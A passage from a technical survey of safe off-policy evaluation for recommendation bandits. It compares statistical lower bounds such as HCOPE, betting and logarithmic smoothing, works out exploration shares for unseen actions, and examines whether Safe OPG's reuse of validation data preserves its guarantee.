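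*High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it relies on a reasonable but false assumption. The paper argues for using such algorithms because, if the environment is changing, assuming that it is stationary may cause more error than assuming that an average is normally distributed. This argument is persuasive where an error rate of 6% instead of 5% hardly matters. It is less persuasive in medicine, although Thomas and colleagues point out that medical researchers commonly use the bootstrap to analyse their results.

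### Newer bounds that need no such approximation

Sakhi and colleagues replace the hard clip with a logarithm. Each weighted reward wᵢrᵢ becomes ln(1 + λwᵢrᵢ)/λ, where λ is a small positive number chosen in advance. With λ = 0.01, a value of 8 becomes 7.7 and a value of 80 becomes 58.8, so large values shrink the most. A simple form of their lower bound is

V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + λwᵢrᵢ)/λ − ln(1/δ)/(λn),

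with probability at least 1 − δ. It has no separate variance or range term, because the logarithm already penalises large weighted rewards. The method needs non-negative rewards, and since it bounds E[w r] from below, it remains valid for policies that use unseen actions.

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting game to test whether the mean of the weighted rewards could be as low as ν. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction b of it on each record, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 − b + b wᵢrᵢ/ν. If the mean is ν, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, we can therefore reject any ν for which the gambler ends up with more than 20 units. The lower bound is the smallest ν that we cannot reject. Ryu and colleagues average the gambler's wealth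 over all fractions b, so the analyst does not have to choose a threshold or λ. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) averages over a short list of fractions instead, and notes that betting bounds are often tighter than empirical Bernstein bounds for skewed data such as importance-weighted rewards.

We can compare these methods on the same policy and the same two logs, again using expected values and all 10,000 records:

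| Method | Extra requirement | Spread log | Peaked log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted reward is known | 0.202 | −0.679 |
| Anderson | All records come from one logging policy | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| HCOPE | Separate records for choosing τ | 0.252 | 0.098 |
| Betting | None | 0.247 | 0.148 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | λ chosen in advance | 0.259 | 0.190 |
| t-test | Average is normally distributed | 0.275 | 0.220 |
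| *Safety threshold C* | | *0.190* | *0.1045* |

With the spread log, every method approves the policy. With the peaked log, HCOPE rejects it, while betting and logarithmic smoothing approve it and keep the guarantee. Some of HCOPE's conservatism therefore comes from its use of an older inequality rather than from the safety requirement.

The betting bound does worse than logarithmic smoothing in this example, although Ryu and colleagues prove a tighter guarantee for it. Their guarantee depends on the variance of the weighted rewards, while the one for logarithmic smoothing depends on a smoothed version of their average square. Here the variance is 2.31 and the average square is 2.4, so using the variance helps little, and averaging over every possible fraction b loosens the bound. Using the variance should help more when the weights are near 1 and most decisions earn a reward.

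Experimental results agree with the table. Sakhi and colleagues turned classification datasets into bandit problems and measured how far each lower bound fell short of the true value. On one dataset with 256 records, the shortfall was 36% for logarithmic smoothing and 92% for an empirical Bernstein bound with clipped weights. With 16,384 records, the shortfalls were 3.5% and 13.8%. They also had each method choose among four policies, including the logging policy, in 110 scenarios. Methods using plain estimates sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy, while those using lower bounds never did. The logging policies in these tests gave every action some probability, so the results show how tight the bounds are only for supported actions.

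The formula that Kiyohara and colleagues use contains r_max, the maximum reward, so it is hard to apply to rewards without a fixed maximum, such as revenue. Clipping the product of weight and reward removes that term. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) instead assumes only that the weighted reward, raised to some power between 1 and 2, has a bounded average.

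### Self-normalised weighting

Self-normalised weighting divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂_SN(π) = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The result always lies between the lowest and highest observed rewards, so a few large weights can't push it to absurd values. However, dividing by the average weight removes the protection against unseen actions, because it in effect assumes they are as good as the policy's other choices. For the policy with 10% unseen actions, the average weight is 0.9, so the estimate is 0.27/0.9 = 0.30.

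For one approximate method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* pairs the bootstrap with a weighted estimator that, for single decisions, is the same as self-normalised weighting. This method can overstate the value of a policy with unseen actions, however many records there are. Bootstrapping the ordinary weighted rewards avoids this error.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound that does correct for it. They subtract a margin from the self-normalised estimate and multiply the result by a factor B, which is at most 1 and falls as the two policies diverge. For the policy with 10% unseen actions, B is just below 0.9, which brings 0.30 back to about 0.27. They then subtract another allowance for the randomness of the contexts. Computing B and the margin requires simulation, and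 the analyst must be able to look up the logging policy's probability for any action in any context, including actions it did not take.

The theorem also assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This assumption fits classification, where one label is correct, but not music recommendation, where a listener may like many songs or skip a favourite.

The evidence on how tight this bound is is mixed. In 100 simulated logs of 10,000 records, Kuzborskij and colleagues found it considerably tighter than three alternatives for δ up to 0.1, and all four stayed below the true value every time. A fifth method, empirical likelihood, came much closer to the true value. However, its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, and at small δ it exceeded the true value too often. Sakhi and colleagues later found the self-normalised bound the loosest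 of five on their main dataset, with a shortfall of 26% even at 16,384 records. Their rewards were noisy, which breaks the bound's assumption of exactly one rewarded action. This may partly explain the difference.

### Bounds that cover many policies at once

Each bound above applies to a single policy. If an organisation has N candidates and fixes the list before looking at the test records, it can replace δ with δ/N so that all N bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This loosens the bounds only moderately because δ appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 candidates, HCOPE's bound on the best-action policy under the spread log falls from 0.252 to 0.210, which is still above the threshold.

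This correction doesn't work directly for a neural network, which has infinitely many possible settings. PAC-Bayesian bounds get around this by treating a policy as a random mixture of deterministic rules. The analyst chooses a reference mixture, called the prior, before seeing the data. The bound then holds for every mixture at once, with a penalty based on the mixture's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Sakhi and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a version of logarithmic smoothing.

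Researchers typically choose a prior that reproduces the logging policy, so that the penalty is smaller for policies similar to it. But such a prior gives zero probability to every rule that picks an unseen action in an ordinary context. If a new policy gives those rules any probability, the divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative. To approve any exploration, the analyst needs a prior that already includes some, such as the logging policy mixed with a small amount of random choice over the whole catalogue.

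Recent work has widened the range of PAC-Bayesian bounds without addressing that problem. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) treats together several ways of limiting large weights, including clipping, provided that the modified weight is proportional to the new policy's probability of the action. This condition rules out clipping the ratio π/π0 itself, as HCOPE does, but allows setting a minimum value for π0. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends Sakhi and colleagues' bound from a single log to a series of logs, each collected under a newer policy. The original bound did not allow retraining on all past data when a new batch arrived, a serious limitation for a service meant to learn from each deployment.

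## How much traffic unseen actions can safely get

Because the lower bound gives unseen actions no credit, we can calculate the largest exploration share that a log can justify.

Start with a policy that picks only logged actions and has a lower bound L. Now suppose the service follows it for a fraction 1 − N of decisions, in every context, and picks unseen actions for the rest. Every importance weight shrinks by the factor 1 − N. If we shrink the clipping threshold τ by the same factor, so do the average, the standard deviation and the range term. The new bound is therefore (1 − N)L, and it exceeds the safety threshold C when

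N < 1 − C/L.

If L is at or below C, the log doesn't justify any exploration. Otherwise, the formula holds for every N at once, because non-negative rewards guarantee that the new policy's value is at least (1 − N) times the old policy's. The service can therefore compute L once and then choose N, without correcting for testing many shares. The number of unseen actions doesn't affect the formula.

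The formula assumes that unseen actions get the same share of traffic in every context. Suppose the best logged song earns 0.5 with half the listeners and 0.1 with the other half, and the service knows which listeners are in each group. With C at 0.19, unseen songs can get at most 37% of traffic if every listener gets the same share. If the service explores first on the 0.1 group, the overall share can reach 62%. But that group would then hear only unseen songs, and the average would not show how badly that might go for them.

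### Three logging policies compared

We can apply the formula to the ten-action example, again using expected values, with 9,500 records for the bound and 500 for choosing τ.

The spread logging policy and the poor peaked policy, which usually picks the worst action, come from the earlier comparison of bounds. The good peaked policy picks the best action just as often. The table also includes a version of the poor peaked policy that randomises 1% of the time instead of 10%. The table's last column shows the share of traffic the service could allow unseen actions if it knew every logged action's reward exactly.

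| Logging policy | Value | C | Logged-only policy tested | L | Largest share | Share if rewards were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, spread | 0.20 | 0.19 | Best action only | 0.250 | 24% | 37% |
| Poor, peaked | 0.11 | 0.1045 | Best blend of logging policy and best action | 0.1041 | None | 65% |
| Poor, peaked | 0.11 | 0.1045 | Even choice among the seven better actions | 0.161 | 35% | 65% |
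| Poor, 1% random | 0.101 | 0.096 | Any | 0.092 | None | 68% |
| Good, peaked | 0.29 | 0.2755 | Best action only | 0.285 | 3.5% | 8% |

With the good logging policy, the threshold is close to the best that logged actions can achieve. Even with perfect knowledge of the logged actions, unseen actions could safely get only 8% of traffic, and sampling error cuts that by more than half.

The poor peaked policy has a lot of room for improvement, but the log has only about 125 records of each better action. The result therefore depends on which policy the service tests. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a common approach, which is to blend the trained policy with the baseline in steps of 10% and keep the blend with the highest lower bound. If the trained policy always picks the best action, no blend works, because moving about 11% of traffic to that action gives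 the highest bound, which falls just short of C. Even if the service used all 10,000 records for the bound, the share would be under 1%.

Choosing evenly among the seven better actions does much better, although its true value is only 0.21. It uses about 875 records per 10,000 instead of 125, so its largest weight is 11 instead of 80. The service gives up some reward for a policy it can show is good, and can then use the difference for exploration.

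With 1% randomisation, the log has about 12 records of each better action, and HCOPE cannot approve any policy, not even the logging policy, because its lower bound on that policy's value is more than 5% below the value itself. This is partly because HCOPE's bound is loose. The formula also holds for logarithmic smoothing if we divide λ by 1 − N. With λ = 0.01 before that division and all 10,000 records, the even choice among seven actions would allow a share of about 15%.

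A poor logging policy leaves room to explore, but the service can use that room only if the log contains enough evidence about a better alternative. The log provides this evidence most reliably when the policy spreads traffic evenly across the actions it tries. A little randomisation can be enough when several alternatives beat the action the policy usually picks, but a log with no randomisation contains no such evidence.

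### The explanation from the film simulation

Kiyohara and colleagues found that DEPSUE explored relatively aggressively when the logging policy was both poor and stochastic. They attribute this to a larger safety margin when the logging policy is poor and a lower bound that improves more easily when it is stochastic. When the logging policy was near-optimal, the margin was small and DEPSUE explored little.

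By their figures, the poorest logging policy had 65% of the optimal policy's value and the best had 94%. With a threshold at 95% of the logging policy's value, and assuming unseen actions earn zero reward, we estimate that those actions could get at most about 39% of traffic under the poorest policy and 11% under the best. These estimates are slightly high, because the optimal policy in the simulator may also choose unseen films.

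The poorest logging policy left the most room for exploration, but it is not among the three settings described as aggressive, so room is not the only factor. That policy was also the most concentrated on bad films, so its log contained the least information about good ones, which is consistent with the ten-action example.

The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. A single parameter controlled both the quality and the randomness of the logging policies, so the experiment could not vary them separately. The second experiment, on labelling Wikipedia articles, has the same limitation, because the worst logging policy was the one that chose at random most often.

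### The 5% rule

There is a much simpler way to explore. The service follows the logging policy for 95% of decisions and picks an unseen action at random for the other 5%. Kiyohara and colleagues call this "Naive Safe Exploration" and use it as a baseline. Its value is

0.95 V(π0) + 0.05 × (average reward of the unseen actions).

If rewards are non-negative, this value is at least 95% of V(π0), however bad the unseen actions are. The service only has to keep running the old system most of the time. It doesn't need a reward model, importance weights, a lower bound or the logging policy's probabilities.

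*Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) shows why no rule can guarantee a larger share without information about rewards. Suppose a new policy gives some logged action less than 95% of the probability it had under the logging policy. If only that action earns any reward, the new policy's value is below 95% of the logging policy's. To be safe whatever the rewards are, a policy must therefore keep at least 95% of every action's old probability, which leaves at most 5% of the traffic for unseen actions.

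The exploration-share formula also gives the 5% rule if the logged-only policy is the logging policy itself and we replace L with its true value, V(π0), since 1 − 0.95 = 5%. HCOPE therefore allows more than 5% only when L is above V(π0), that is, when the log is enough to prove some other policy better than the current one. In the example, this is possible for the poor spread policy (L is 0.250 and V(π0) is 0.20) and the poor peaked one (0.161 and 0.11). For the good policy, L is 0.285 and V(π0) is 0.29, so the 5% rule allows more exploration than the 3.5% that HCOPE certifies. The rule also allows more with the 1% random policy, where HCOPE certifies nothing.

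HCOPE can do worse with 10,000 records than a method that uses none, because it treats the threshold as a fixed number and estimates the new policy's value from scratch, without accounting for how much the two policies have in common. If the log happened to contain unusually generous listeners, both policies would look better than they are, but the difference between them would change much less.

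A bound on the difference makes use of this. *Δ-OPE* (2024) estimates how much a new policy improves on the one in production, and finds that the estimate varies less when the two policies' estimates move together. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also tests a lower bound on the gain over a baseline, on records that it did not use for training. To adapt the idea to a 95% threshold, we can give each record the value

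dᵢ = [wᵢ − 0.95] rᵢ,

where wᵢ is the new policy's importance weight. With non-negative rewards, the expected value of dᵢ is at most V(π) − 0.95 V(π0), even if the new policy uses unseen actions. A lower bound above zero therefore shows that the policy is safe.

With the good logging policy, most rewards come from the best action. If the new policy picks that action 93.4% of the time and unseen actions 6.6% of the time, its weight on records of the best action is about 1.02, so subtracting 0.95 leaves 0.07. The standard deviation falls from about 0.46 for the weighted rewards to 0.13 for the differences. We can then certify a share of about 6.6% for unseen actions by applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to the differences, compared with 3.5% from HCOPE and 5% from the simple rule. With perfect knowledge, the maximum share would still be 8%.

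The difference bound also avoids a small problem with estimating the threshold. The 5% rule guarantees 95% of the logging policy's true value, but the service has to estimate that value from the log. Suppose the spread logging policy is running and the unseen actions earn 0.1 on average. The rule's true value is then 0.195, above the true threshold of 0.19. But with 10,000 records, there is about a 9% chance that the average logged reward is high enough to put the estimated threshold above 0.195. The rule would then fall below the estimated threshold even though it meets the guarantee.

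Negative rewards are a more serious problem. If an unseen product can lead to a refund that counts as −1, a 5% share could reduce the value from 0.20 to 0.14. When the worst possible reward is r_min, the largest share that is safe without estimation becomes

N = (V(π0) − C) / (V(π0) − r_min).

With a threshold of 0.19, this is only 0.8%.

The 5% rule also doesn't improve the policy during a deployment, because it keeps following the old one. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) gives an online version that adapts. The algorithm plays a default action until it has built up enough budget to try others with little risk, and returns to the default when the budget runs low. It can find better actions this way, but it requires continual updates to a live policy, which many organisations want to avoid.

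### Collecting better data for the next round

The policy the service deploys now will produce the next log. If an unseen action gets some traffic, the next lower bound can use its actual rewards instead of assuming they are zero. How much this helps depends on how the service divides its exploration among actions.

*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes a common industry practice. To keep 95% of the current policy's performance, a company sends 95% of traffic to that policy and spreads the other 5% evenly over all actions. This is safe, but much of the exploration goes to actions that already have plenty of data. In the ten-action example, the two unseen actions get only 0.5% of traffic each, or 1% together.

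The difference matters when the service later tries to certify a new action. Suppose the spread logging policy was running and one of the unseen actions earns 0.4, more than anything in the old log. After 10,000 decisions under the common practice, the service has about 50 records of that action. With 1/20 of the new log set aside, HCOPE's lower bound for always choosing that action is −0.03, below the threshold of 0.19. If the 5% goes only to the two unseen actions, there are about 250 records and the lower bound is 0.253, so the service could switch to the new action entirely.

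Zhu and Kveton look for the safe policy that maximizes the probability of its least likely action. They measure a policy by g, one divided by its smallest action probability. A low g means no action is badly short of data, so the log is useful for evaluating many different policies later.

Their solution, called water-filling, works in two steps when the service knows nothing about rewards:

1. Multiply every action's current probability by the required fraction of performance, for example 0.95. This keeps the policy safe whatever the rewards are.
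2. Give the remaining probability to the least likely action until it catches up with the next one, then raise both together, and continue until nothing is left.

In the paper's example, the current policy picks three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the new policy must keep 80% of its performance. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives 8%, 24% and 48%, which leaves 20 percentage points to distribute. The first 16 raise the rarest action from 8% to 24%, and the last 4 go equally to the two rarer actions, raising each to 26%. The new policy picks the three actions 26%, 26% and 48% of the time.

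Following the current policy 80% of the time and choosing uniformly at random otherwise would give the rarest action only about 15% of traffic. This mix could safely include more random choices, because they also return some traffic to the most common action. Zhu and Kveton account for this by raising the random share to 45%, the highest safe level. The rarest action then gets 20.5%, still less than 26%, because uniform exploration also gives traffic to the middle action, which doesn't need it yet.

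They also prove that a uniform mix with the largest safe random part is optimal if the current policy uses at most two different probabilities, or if the safety requirement is loose enough to allow choosing every action with equal probability. The spread logging policy meets the first condition because it gives each logged action a probability of 12.5% and each unseen action zero. A uniform mix can therefore match water-filling, but only if the service randomises 25% of decisions instead of 5%. Both methods then give each unseen action 2.5%, the same as the 5% rule does.

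A peaked logging policy has three different probabilities, and the methods separate:

| Way of exploring | Each unseen action | Each of the seven rare logged actions | Favourite action | Exploration share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% spread over all ten actions | 0.5% | 1.69% | 87.2% | 1% |
| 5% on unseen actions only | 2.5% | 1.19% | 86.7% | 5% |
| Water-filling | 1.48% | 1.48% | 86.7% | 3% |

Water-filling has the highest minimum, but it directs some exploration to logged actions that have almost as little data as the unseen ones. That is sensible if the favourite action may be poor, since any of the other nine could be better. The 5% rule is better if the main goal is exposure for new songs.

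Zhu and Kveton connect g to the quality of the policies that a service can later train. If it picks the policy with the highest IPS estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's value falls short of the best possible by no more than

14 g √( |X| ln(4K|X|n/δ) / (2n) ),

where |X| is the number of different contexts and K the number of actions. In the peaked example, water-filling cuts g from 200 to 68 compared with spreading 5% over all actions. The guarantee becomes about three times tighter, which would otherwise take roughly nine times as much data. But with 10,000 records and a single context, the limit is still about 27, while rewards cannot exceed 1. The theorem supports spreading data more evenly, but it doesn't say how good the trained policy will be at this scale.

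### Using what the service already knows

When earlier data provide a plausible range for each action's reward, the service can explore more. It can lower an action's probability below 95% of its old value as long as gains from other actions make up for the loss. To check this cautiously, Zhu and Kveton assume the highest plausible reward for every action that falls below that level and the lowest plausible reward for every action that rises above it. For an unseen action with rewards between 0 and 1, the lowest plausible reward is zero, as in HCOPE.

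In a two-action example, the current policy picks the rare action 20% of the time and the common action 80%, and the new policy must keep 90% of its performance. If the common action is estimated to be twice as good, the safe design gives the rare action 33% of traffic. If the rare action is estimated to be twice as good, the design splits traffic evenly. A fixed mix of 90% current policy and 10% random choice gives the rare action 23% in both cases, because it doesn't use the estimates.

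Zhu and Kveton also ran simulations with 100 actions whose rewards depended on their features. The fixed mix never violated the safety requirement, but it collected less informative data and led to worse choices afterwards. A design without the safety requirement collected the best data but often violated the requirement. Their safe design met the requirement and, on images of handwritten digits, did almost as well as the unsafe one. However, they drew the current policies at random, so policies that almost always pick one action were very unlikely. The small gap between the safe and unsafe designs may not carry over to services with near-deterministic policies.

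The best data also depend on what the service wants to learn. Wan and colleagues note that Zhu and Kveton's design collects data for evaluating every possible policy, which is wasteful if the service only wants to compare one candidate with the current policy. Suppose the current policy picks three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the candidate picks them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The third action contributes equally to both policies' values, so data on it don't help estimate the difference. Wan and colleagues' design would therefore split all the traffic between the other two actions if there were no safety requirement, but a safety requirement forces it to keep most of the third action's traffic.

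Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that uniform logging minimises the worst-case error when the designer knows nothing about either the rewards or the policy to be evaluated. If the designer knows anything about the rewards, other designs are better. In one simulation, with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the ten best, 1,000 records from a logging policy focused on promising items were as useful as 100,000 from a uniform one. But a focused policy is risky for new items, because it leaves out everything that the existing reward estimates rank low, so the log would contain no data to correct those estimates if they were wrong.

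They also give a condition under which including an action is sure to reduce the error of an IPS estimate, compared with leaving it out. Its probability in context x must exceed

1 / ( μ (n Pr(x) + 1) ),

where μ is the action's mean reward in that context and Pr(x) is how often the context occurs. For an unseen action that earns 0.1, with 10,000 records and a single context, this is about 0.1%, so even the common practice gives it enough. If there are 1,000 equally common contexts, it rises to 91%. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a lower probability may still help. But it shows how thin a small exploration share becomes once the service wants to know which listeners like a new song, and not just how many.

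### Combining the old log with the new one

After the next deployment, the service has two logs and can use both, though only the newer one contains the previously unseen actions. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, explain that analysts can weight every record using the average of the logging policies, with each policy counted in proportion to the records it supplied. Each policy may then give some actions zero probability, as long as the average does not.

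Suppose the service has 10,000 old records from the spread logging policy and 10,000 new ones collected with the 5% rule. An unseen action had a probability of 0 in the old log and 2.5% in the new one, so its average probability is 1.25%. If it earns 0.4, a policy that always picks it has an expected estimate of 0.0125 × 80 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is correct. If the analyst instead computes each record's weight from the policy that produced it, the old log contributes nothing and the expected estimate is only 0.2. For policies that both logs cover, both methods are correct on average, but weighting by the average policy never gives a larger variance when the number of records from each policy is fixed in advance.

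## Training a policy against the bound

The exploration-share formula needs a policy with a known lower bound, so a service must first find one. With ten actions and no context, an engineer can try the obvious candidates by hand. A policy for thousands of songs is usually a neural network with too many parameters to set by hand. Safe OPG trains such a network and uses the lower bound during training to control how cautious the policy becomes.

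### How Safe OPG works

Kiyohara and colleagues split the log into two equal folds. They use the first to improve the policy and the second to compute its lower bound, V̂₋(π). They seek the policy with the highest estimated value on the first fold among those whose bound on the second fold is above C.

To pursue it, training adjusts the network's parameters ψ to increase

L(π) = (1 − α) V̂(π) + α H(π) + λ R(π).

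V̂(π) is the direct method's estimate of the policy's value. Its gradient is

∇V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) ∇ ln π(a|xᵢ),

where the inner sum covers every available action. An unseen action therefore affects training through its predicted reward q̂, even though it has no logged one.

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Kiyohara and colleagues take this term from Chen and colleagues to encourage exploration, and set α to 0.1.

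R(π) is a reward-weighted imitation term:

R(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ln π(aᵢ|xᵢ).

It increases when the policy gives more probability to logged actions that earned a reward. If a listener skipped a song, the reward is 0 and the record adds nothing.

The multiplier λ sets the strength of imitation and starts at zero. Each pass makes two updates:

1. ψ ← ψ + η_ψ ∇L(π), using the first fold.
2. λ ← max{0, λ − η_λ (V̂₋(π) − C)}, using the second fold.

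λ rises when the bound is below C, which makes the next policy imitate the log more closely, and falls when the bound is above C. Kiyohara and colleagues run 10,000 passes, with learning rates of 0.001 for ψ and 0.01 for λ. The algorithm then returns the latest policy, even if its bound is below C.

Only the safety check in Safe OPG is model-free, although the paper describes the whole method that way. V̂(π) uses the same reward model that rated unseen films too highly in the paper's simulation.

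### One pass with numbers

Suppose the spread logging policy collected the 10,000 records of the ten-action example, so C is 0.19. The reward model makes the same mistakes as before, predicting 0.35 for the best logged action and 0.4 for each unseen action, which actually earns 0.1. The new policy has one adjustable score per action, and an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. All scores start at zero, so each action starts with a probability of 10%.

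The predicted-reward term pushes an action's score up or down by 0.9 × π(a) × (q̂(a) − V̂), where V̂ is 0.245. The imitation term pushes it by λ × (π0(a) q(a) − 0.2 π(a)), where 0.2 is the average logged reward. The entropy term has no effect yet because the policy is already as random as possible.

| Action | Push from predicted reward | Push from imitation, per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Best logged action | +0.009 | +0.0175 |
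| Each middling action | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Worst logged action | −0.013 | −0.0075 |
| Each unseen action | +0.014 | −0.02 |

On the first pass λ is zero, so the unseen actions get the largest increase. The change is tiny at this learning rate, and the policy stays close to uniform.

The second fold has 5,000 records, of which 250 are used to choose τ. Every logged action has a weight of 0.1/0.125 = 0.8, so the weighted average is 0.16 and the lower bound is about 0.146. The bound is 0.044 below C, so λ rises from 0 to 0.00044. If the shortfall stayed the same, λ would reach 0.7 after about 1,600 passes. The imitation term would then outweigh the high predictions, and the unseen actions' scores would start to fall.

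### Why it chooses so few unseen actions

No record contains an unseen action, so raising its probability never increases R(π) and leaves less probability for actions that do increase it. Aouali and Sakhi (2026) study the same formula as a training objective in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*. With unlimited data, the policy that maximises it gives each action a probability proportional to q(x, a) π0(a|x), which is zero for every unseen action. In the example, this policy picks the best action 18.75% of the time, each middling action 12.5% and the worst 6.25%.

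Kiyohara and colleagues also attribute Safe OPG's low exploration to the imitation term's inability to evaluate unseen actions. The bound reduces exploration further by counting the rewards of those actions as zero.

In the example, we can solve for the point where training would settle, with the bound equal to C and the scores no longer changing. Without the entropy term, λ is about 0.59 and unseen actions get 9% of traffic. A policy that combined unseen actions with only the best logged action could give the unseen actions 16% on the same fold. The trained policy gives them less because the imitation term keeps the weaker logged actions in use.

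Adding the entropy term with α = 0.1 lowers the unseen actions' share to about 2.5%. The term rewards randomness over the whole catalogue, so it also moves traffic to mediocre logged actions. This lowers the bound, and λ rises to about 1.9 to compensate, which reduces the unseen actions' share by more than the entropy term had raised it. A term that rewarded the exploration share directly would avoid this side effect.

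### Searching first and testing once

Thomas and colleagues had proposed a simpler design in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Their algorithm puts one-fifth of the data into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to search for a single candidate policy, then uses the test set to compute one lower bound on that policy's performance. If the bound reaches the required performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the service can keep its current policy.

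For each candidate policy, the search uses the training data to predict the lower bound that a test set of the actual size would give. Among policies predicted to pass the test, it chooses the one with the highest estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

With little data, this search tends to find policies that do very well on the training set but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried restricting the search to blends of a new policy with the initial one, using cross-validation to choose how far the blend could move from the initial policy. On the mountain car problem, this restriction reduced the number of runs needed to produce a safe improvement with the HCOPE bound from 900 to 400.

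The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the search. An engineer could use a reward model that badly overrates unseen actions, and the only downside would be more failed tests. Safe OPG itself could be used for the search.

Researchers still use this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models, selecting a candidate model and then running a separate safety test on it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* reports that its version kept the rate of wrongly approved policies at or below 5% across more than 2,000 simulated repetitions.

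### Does Safe OPG keep the guarantee?

HCOPE's theorem requires the policy to be independent of the records used to test it. Kiyohara and colleagues write that their validation scheme meets this requirement, since only the first fold enters the policy's gradient. But they use the second fold to set λ, which affects every later policy update, so the final policy, after 10,000 passes, depends on both folds.

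Thomas and colleagues illustrate the danger with an algorithm that tests two policies on the same data and returns one if either passes. Each test wrongly approves an unsafe policy with probability up to δ, so the algorithm can return an unsafe policy with probability up to 2δ. Testing more policies raises that limit.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analyse the harder case in which earlier results influence what the analyst tests next. The common examples they list include tuning a training setting and deciding when to stop training. If the earlier results contain k bits of information about the test data, the chance of error, δ, can grow by a factor of up to 2ᵏ, so ten bits could multiply it by 1,024. Safe OPG uses a number from the second fold in every training pass. Even one bit per pass would allow a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰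 over 10,000 passes, so this argument gives Safe OPG no useful guarantee.

The actual error is probably much smaller, because λ is a single number that only makes the policy more or less cautious. The network cannot learn from it which songs happened to do well in the second fold. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They train classifiers on one dataset and use another to set the multipliers that enforce constraints. If the training data alone determine which model each multiplier setting produces, the error in checking the constraints depends on the number of constraints and not on the size of the model.

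Safe OPG doesn't meet that condition. It changes λ after each gradient step, so the policy depends on the current and all earlier values of λ. Cotter and colleagues tested a similar simultaneous method that had no guarantee. On simulated data, it came closer to meeting the constraint on new records than training and checking on all the data together, but it was slightly less accurate. The benefit was largest for the most complex models. These results support using two folds, but they don't establish a 5% error rate.

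The looseness of the HCOPE bound gives further protection. Where Safe OPG settles without the entropy term, the bound is about 3.4 standard errors below the weighted average. If averages were normally distributed, an error that large would occur in about one log in 2,500, instead of the one in 20 that δ allows. At that rate, the total chance of error could reach 5% only after a little over 100 independent tests. Safe OPG runs 10,000 tests, but consecutive policies are nearly identical, so their errors mostly occur on the same logs.

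Thomas and colleagues make a similar argument for Daedalus2, an algorithm that reuses old test data when searching for the next improvement. They acknowledge that this can bias the test, but expect the bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh the bias. Across their three test problems, the algorithm wrongly classified a policy as safe less than 0.6% of the time, even with the tighter approximate bounds.

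Safe OPG may therefore violate the threshold less often than δ allows, but this is an empirical expectation, not a proven guarantee. The expectation would be weaker with a tighter bound, such as a t-test or logarithmic smoothing, because there would be less margin to offset the reuse.

### Ways to restore the guarantee

The simplest fix is to keep some records out of training entirely and test the final policy on them once. Safe OPG could still use its second fold to set λ, but the decision to deploy would depend only on the held-out records.

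Training would then need to aim for a bound above C. Safe OPG reduces λ whenever the bound exceeds C, so its final policy tends to have a bound close to C. If the bound were recomputed on the same number of fresh records, it would fall below C about half the time by chance.

Another approach is to fix a list of candidates in advance. A service could choose twenty values of λ, train a policy for each on the first fold alone, and test all twenty on the second fold with δ/20 in place of δ. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a comparable method to decide how many answers a language model should generate before keeping the best one. It computes a lower bound on the improvement for each number on a fixed list and keeps the current policy if no bound is above zero. The bounds are designed to hold simultaneously, but the guarantee is only approximate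 in finite samples.

We can compare the costs for the policy that always picks the best logged action under the spread logging policy, with 10,000 records in total:

| Design | Records in the deciding test | Lower bound | Largest exploration share | Valid guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal folds, with the second reused | 5,000 | 0.226 | 16% | No |
| Twenty fixed values of λ, each tested at δ/20 | 5,000 | 0.193 | 2% | Yes |
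| Three equal folds, with one untouched | 3,333 | 0.205 | 7% | Yes |
| One-fifth for training, one test on the rest | 8,000 | 0.244 | 22% | Yes |

The one-fifth split allows more exploration than Safe OPG's even split and keeps the guarantee. But it leaves only 2,000 records for training, or about 250 for each logged action. That is plenty for ten actions without context, but much too little for a network that has to learn the tastes of many kinds of listeners.

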